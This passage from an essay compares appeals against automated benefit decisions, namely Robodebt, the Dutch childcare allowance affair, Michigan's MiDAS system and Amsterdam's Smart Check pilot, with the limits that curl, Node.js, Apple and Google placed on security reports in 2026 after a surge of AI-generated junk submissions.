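Stewart's evidence that access matters comes from 168 legal and regulatory cases. In the finished cases, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in one of 11. Among people with access, detailed explanations made almost no difference. Stewart warns that people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, and that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove.

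Stewart's classification of cases may widen the gap further. Stewart counted a borderline case as partial access if the claim was specific and testable, and as no access if it was vague, so some weak cases may have gone into the "no access" group because they were weak. The numbers support the point that people rarely win without evidence, but they can't show how many more would win if they could run tests.

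Testing a system with altered inputs also can't show whether a flaw is real. A system that gives the same wrong answer to all 50 versions would pass, and one that changes its answer may have been right the first time. The researcher who found strangers' orders on the shop's website would do better to ask that an engineer open the address. The test is more useful to the researcher in 30th place, who can't point to an error and needs to know whether a plainer writing style or a shorter track record put the report there.

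## Inquiries and incidents in benefits and security

In the largest known failures of automated benefits systems, people appealed and some won. The agencies corrected those cases but kept using the method that had caused the errors. In the security incidents of 2026, researchers often had no decision to appeal, because organisations turned their reports away before anyone judged them.

### Debts from an average

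Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared each share with what the person had declared for that fortnight.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300 (invented round figures), the software calculates an overpayment of A$100 a fortnight, and the agency demands A$1,300 that the student doesn't owe.

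The agency wrote to people and asked them to confirm the yearly figure or enter their pay for each fortnight online. It used the average for anyone who didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that might be years old. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the law.

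Someone who objected could ask the agency for a review and then go to a tribunal. In March 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed against such rulings nor applied them to anyone else. An appeal would have taken the question to a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions. Without an appeal, the rulings stayed private, and other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them.

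The practice ended only after court cases. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the agency cancelled her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

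### A Dutch rule that judges upheld

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years it could demand back the whole year's allowance over a mistake such as a missing signature or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution. A parent who had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of their own share could have to repay the full €10,000.

In the Netherlands, a machine learning model scored benefit applications and selected the riskiest for manual checks. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials, not the model, ordered repayments, under a strict reading of the law. They also stopped payments to every client of some childminding agencies that they suspected of fraud.

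Parents could file an objection with the tax authority and then go to court, but many never learned what they had supposedly done wrong, and the authority gave some courts incomplete files. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a judge who got all the facts right could still uphold a ruinous repayment demand.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman described the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. Parliament set up an inquiry only after reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and persistent questions from a few MPs. The inquiry's 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and wronged parents became entitled to €30,000 each.

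### Fraud by default in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases by fixed rules. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals decision, sets out the claimants' account of how it worked. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. A claimant accused of taking $1,000 too much then owed the $1,000 plus a $4,000 penalty.

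People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. The state's Auditor General found in 2016 that the agency left most calls to its phone line unanswered.

A federal lawsuit pressured the agency to recheck its decisions. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports the results, which allow a rare comparison.

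| Who decided | Fraud decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when a person took part, but those cases still included some 9,900 false accusations. The difference doesn't measure how much human review reduced errors, because staff may have handled clearer cases.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for the violation of due process. The state settled for $20 million, seven years after the software had stopped making these decisions alone.

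### A fault that came out in a pilot

Amsterdam found the faults in its system before putting it into regular use. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications and picked some for investigation. A council of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city objected to the whole idea. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data.

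The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The city dropped it. Applicants would have struggled to find this fault through appeals, because each would have seen only their own investigation, which might have been justified.

The older systems needed different repairs. Better notice would have helped most in Michigan, where many people never reached a reviewer in time. Dutch judges endorsed the rule that did the damage. Australia's tribunal members decided correctly, but nobody outside each case could use their decisions. The agency should have been required to check, each time it lost, how many other debts rested on the same calculation. A bug bounty platform repeats Australia's mistake on a smaller scale if it reopens one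 report after a complaint without searching for others closed on the same ground.

### A crash that never happened

The organisations that restricted security reports in 2026 did so to protect their staff's time, and curl's experience shows why. In the slides on AI reports, Stenberg examines a fabricated report that named a nonexistent function, described a crash that does not happen, and included the transcript of a debugging session that nobody had run.

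By 2025, according to TechSpot, the share of reports to curl's bug bounty that proved to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. Finding one real flaw therefore meant reading more than 20 reports on average, up from fewer than seven.

In February 2026, curl ended its bounty for vulnerability reports, left HackerOne, and began taking reports by email and on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, the new channels worked less well than expected, and curl returned to HackerOne a month later, still without payments. By April, Stenberg no longer considered fabricated reports a problem, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was above its 2024 level.

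Ending the payments probably helped, but AI models were also improving during those months. Google's experience suggests that better models alone were not enough. Its open-source bounty still offered rewards of $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), and in October Google still described most of its automated submissions as invalid. This is only weak evidence, because the two programs cover different software.

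After curl returned to HackerOne, it again accepted reports from anyone who had found a flaw. Other organisations limited who could report flaws or how many reports they could submit.

| Organisation | Restriction began | Who can't file | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js | Early 2026 | Newcomers, and researchers with a low score | A private message to the security team |
| Apple | June 2026 | Anyone who has reached the limit on open reports | A request for a higher limit |
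| Google | October 2026 | Anyone with a product flaw in its open-source software | Other Google programs, or a patch |

HackerOne paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had sped up bug reporting faster than recipients could sort through the reports and fix the bugs, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

### Locked out by someone else's verdict

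Node.js is open-source software for running JavaScript programs on servers. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that its security team received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than it could handle. The project began requiring reporters to have a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0. At first, newcomers could still file a limited number of reports, but the project ended that exception on February 19.

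Signal is the average number of reputation points per report. A researcher with one resolved flaw (seven points) and one report marked "not applicable" (minus five) has a Signal of exactly 1.0 and can file with Node.js. If another company then wrongly marks a third report "not applicable", the average falls to −1 and the researcher can no longer use the Node.js form. Node.js has made no decision that the researcher could appeal. HackerOne's mediators won't take up the dispute with the other company, because they require a positive Signal.

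These people can still join a workspace on Slack, a group chat service, and privately message one of the volunteers and staff who manage Node.js security releases. This keeps a route open for serious findings, and it takes more effort than submitting a form, which should deter some spam. But a chat message has no report number or status, so a researcher who gets no reply will find it harder to show what they sent and when.

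The restriction also keeps newcomers from building a record at Node.js, so they have to earn their first points from another program. If enough programs adopt the same rule, newcomers will have few places left to earn them.

### Apple's limit and the Bynario reports

In June 2026, Apple capped how many security bug reports each researcher can have open at once, rather than limiting reports by the researcher's reputation, and added a 30-day wait for those who reach the cap. Apple attributed the change to the growing volume of AI-generated submissions and said researchers "can easily request an increase", in a statement to the *Financial Times* quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*.

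The newspaper learned of the cap from Bynario, a seven-person security firm in Milan that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. Bynario sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026 before reaching the cap, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

Accounts differ on which reports the limit stopped. MacRumors and 9to5Mac write that five reports went through before the limit blocked further ones. TechSpot writes that the limit blocked those five at first, including one about a flaw in Screen Sharing, the macOS feature for controlling a Mac from another computer. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, also writes that the limit initially kept Bynario from filing the Screen Sharing report.

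If so, the delay was short, since Apple fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-43760, on July 27, at most eight weeks after the cap began. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and other finders, so Apple might have fixed the flaw even without Bynario's report. Valsorda has such cases in mind when questioning the value of outside reports.

9to5Mac reports that Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing the rest of its findings because of the *Financial Times* story, which was published in early August, after the July fix. These findings included a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple's published route was to request a higher limit, but these findings were reviewed because of a newspaper article, and few researchers can count on press coverage.

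A cap usefully makes researchers choose which findings to report first, and Bynario knows better than Apple which of its 50 is the most serious. How well this works depends on how quickly Apple closes reports. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days. If the cap were five (Apple hasn't disclosed the number) and each report stayed open for 90 days, a firm could file about 20 a year, and 50 findings would take two and a half years.

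Apple's bounty guidelines have a better rule for researchers it has suspended. Apple may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit AI findings that no person has validated, and more than two such pauses can lead to permanent removal. Even during a pause, Apple will process a report that captures the right "Target Flag", a value planted in the operating system that an attacker can obtain only by defeating a particular protection. Apple also accepts a fully packaged virtual copy of the system that clearly demonstrates the flaw.

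The same exception would suit the cap, because this kind of proof is quick to check no matter how many reports the researcher has open. Ticong proposes a faster route based on whether Apple can reproduce the flaw and on the researcher's history. Reproducibility is the fairer test, since judging by history would shut out newcomers, as it does at Node.js. The weakness of relying on reproducibility is that Target Flags don't exist for every type of flaw, and packaging a whole operating system takes skill and time.

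GitHub filters security reports mainly by evidence. In May, it told researchers that a complete report must include a working demonstration of the flaw and its effect on security, according to Help Net Security. It also closes reports about topics on its published list of ineligible topics as "not applicable", which can prevent a researcher from submitting reports to Node.js.

### Google stops taking reports

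On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. In a notice on its rules page, quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google attributed the freeze to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The freeze doesn't affect earlier reports or, according to Poireault, reports about the supply chain, the systems that build and distribute the software. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

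This restriction applies even to researchers with a good record or a working demonstration. Suppose that 95% of 1,000 reports are invalid and that each takes half an hour to read. Google's engineers would save 500 hours by reading none of them, but they would turn away 50 valid reports. Reading them all would take ten hours per valid report. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a serious flaw in software as widely used as Go, but perhaps not on a minor one in a project that few people run, and a freeze doesn't distinguish between the two.

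Google suggests that researchers look for flaws covered by its other bounties or turn to the Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to Google's open-source projects. Markovic notes that some flaws affecting Google Cloud products may still qualify for the other bounties.

Asking for a patch filters out people who don't understand what they have found. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, made a similar request in May, when different people using the same tools were swamping the kernel's security mailing list with duplicates. But Stenberg says AI tools now produce patches too, so this filter may not work for long.

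A patch can also help an attacker if it becomes public before users install it. In August, the security firm Calif compared versions of macOS from before and after two Screen Sharing fixes. Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* describes how its researchers built working attacks on both flaws in about four hours.

### Who can go elsewhere

A security researcher has options that a benefits claimant lacks. A family accused by the Dutch tax authority had no other tax authority to take its claim to. Bynario could talk to a newspaper, and on July 29, two days after Apple's fix, it published an account of the Screen Sharing flaw. TechSpot reports that one of the exploits Bynario found could have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market.

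Researchers can also withhold their findings. Pedro Vilaça had found a more dangerous flaw in Screen Sharing, one that needed no password, and never reported it. Fitzl recounts in *Inside the screensharingd bugs* that Vilaça discovered the July update had removed it, apparently as a side effect of another fix. After ten years of contributing, Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, no longer expected to send original research to certain programs that, in Shah's view, couldn't tell established researchers from people with no credibility.

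These options put pressure on companies, but Apple pays nothing for a flaw that a researcher discloses before Apple fixes it, and early disclosure puts users at risk.

Publicity doesn't always change a decision either. *No Bounty for Mysk* gives only the researchers' side of a dispute with Apple over a macOS flaw they reported in October 2025. After five months, Apple told them that their report was a duplicate, and it later refused a bounty. They doubt that two people independently reported such an old flaw at about the same time. Such a coincidence is less surprising now that many people run the same AI tools, but the only way to check is to see the other report and its date.

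These cases don't show how common such failures are. Robodebt, the Dutch affair and MiDAS are well documented because they harmed enough people to prompt inquiries and lawsuits, and Bynario's trouble became known because a newspaper wrote about it. Smaller failures may be more frequent or very rare. Appeal statistics can't show how often restrictions on reporting fail, because they leave out researchers who find the reporting form closed and give up.

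An organisation could estimate what share of the reports it excludes are valid by reviewing a random sample of them. If Google's engineers read 200 reports that the freeze would have kept out and found two valid ones, the true share would probably be between 0.1% and 3.6%. At half an hour per report, this would take 100 hours. Apple could compare reports from researchers who have a higher limit with reports from those who don't, though the comparison could be skewed because Apple probably raises the limit for better researchers.

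Users don't hear about a report while it waits, and even after a fix they may not learn how serious the flaw was. Apple described CVE-2026-43760 as a way for an app to reach "user-sensitive data". Fitzl notes that Bynario considered this a serious understatement, because someone with the Screen Sharing password could have run commands with full control of the Mac.

Another Screen Sharing flaw, also credited to Bynario, let attackers in without valid credentials, and Macs with the July update were still vulnerable to it. Apple released an emergency fix on August 6. Six days later, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using the flaw to take over Macs and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Vilaça had earlier counted around 40,000 Macs with Screen Sharing reachable from the internet. There is no evidence that Apple's cap delayed this second report or led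 to the attacks. If it had, the owners of those Macs could not have found out in time to object, and their most useful option would have been to turn Screen Sharing off.
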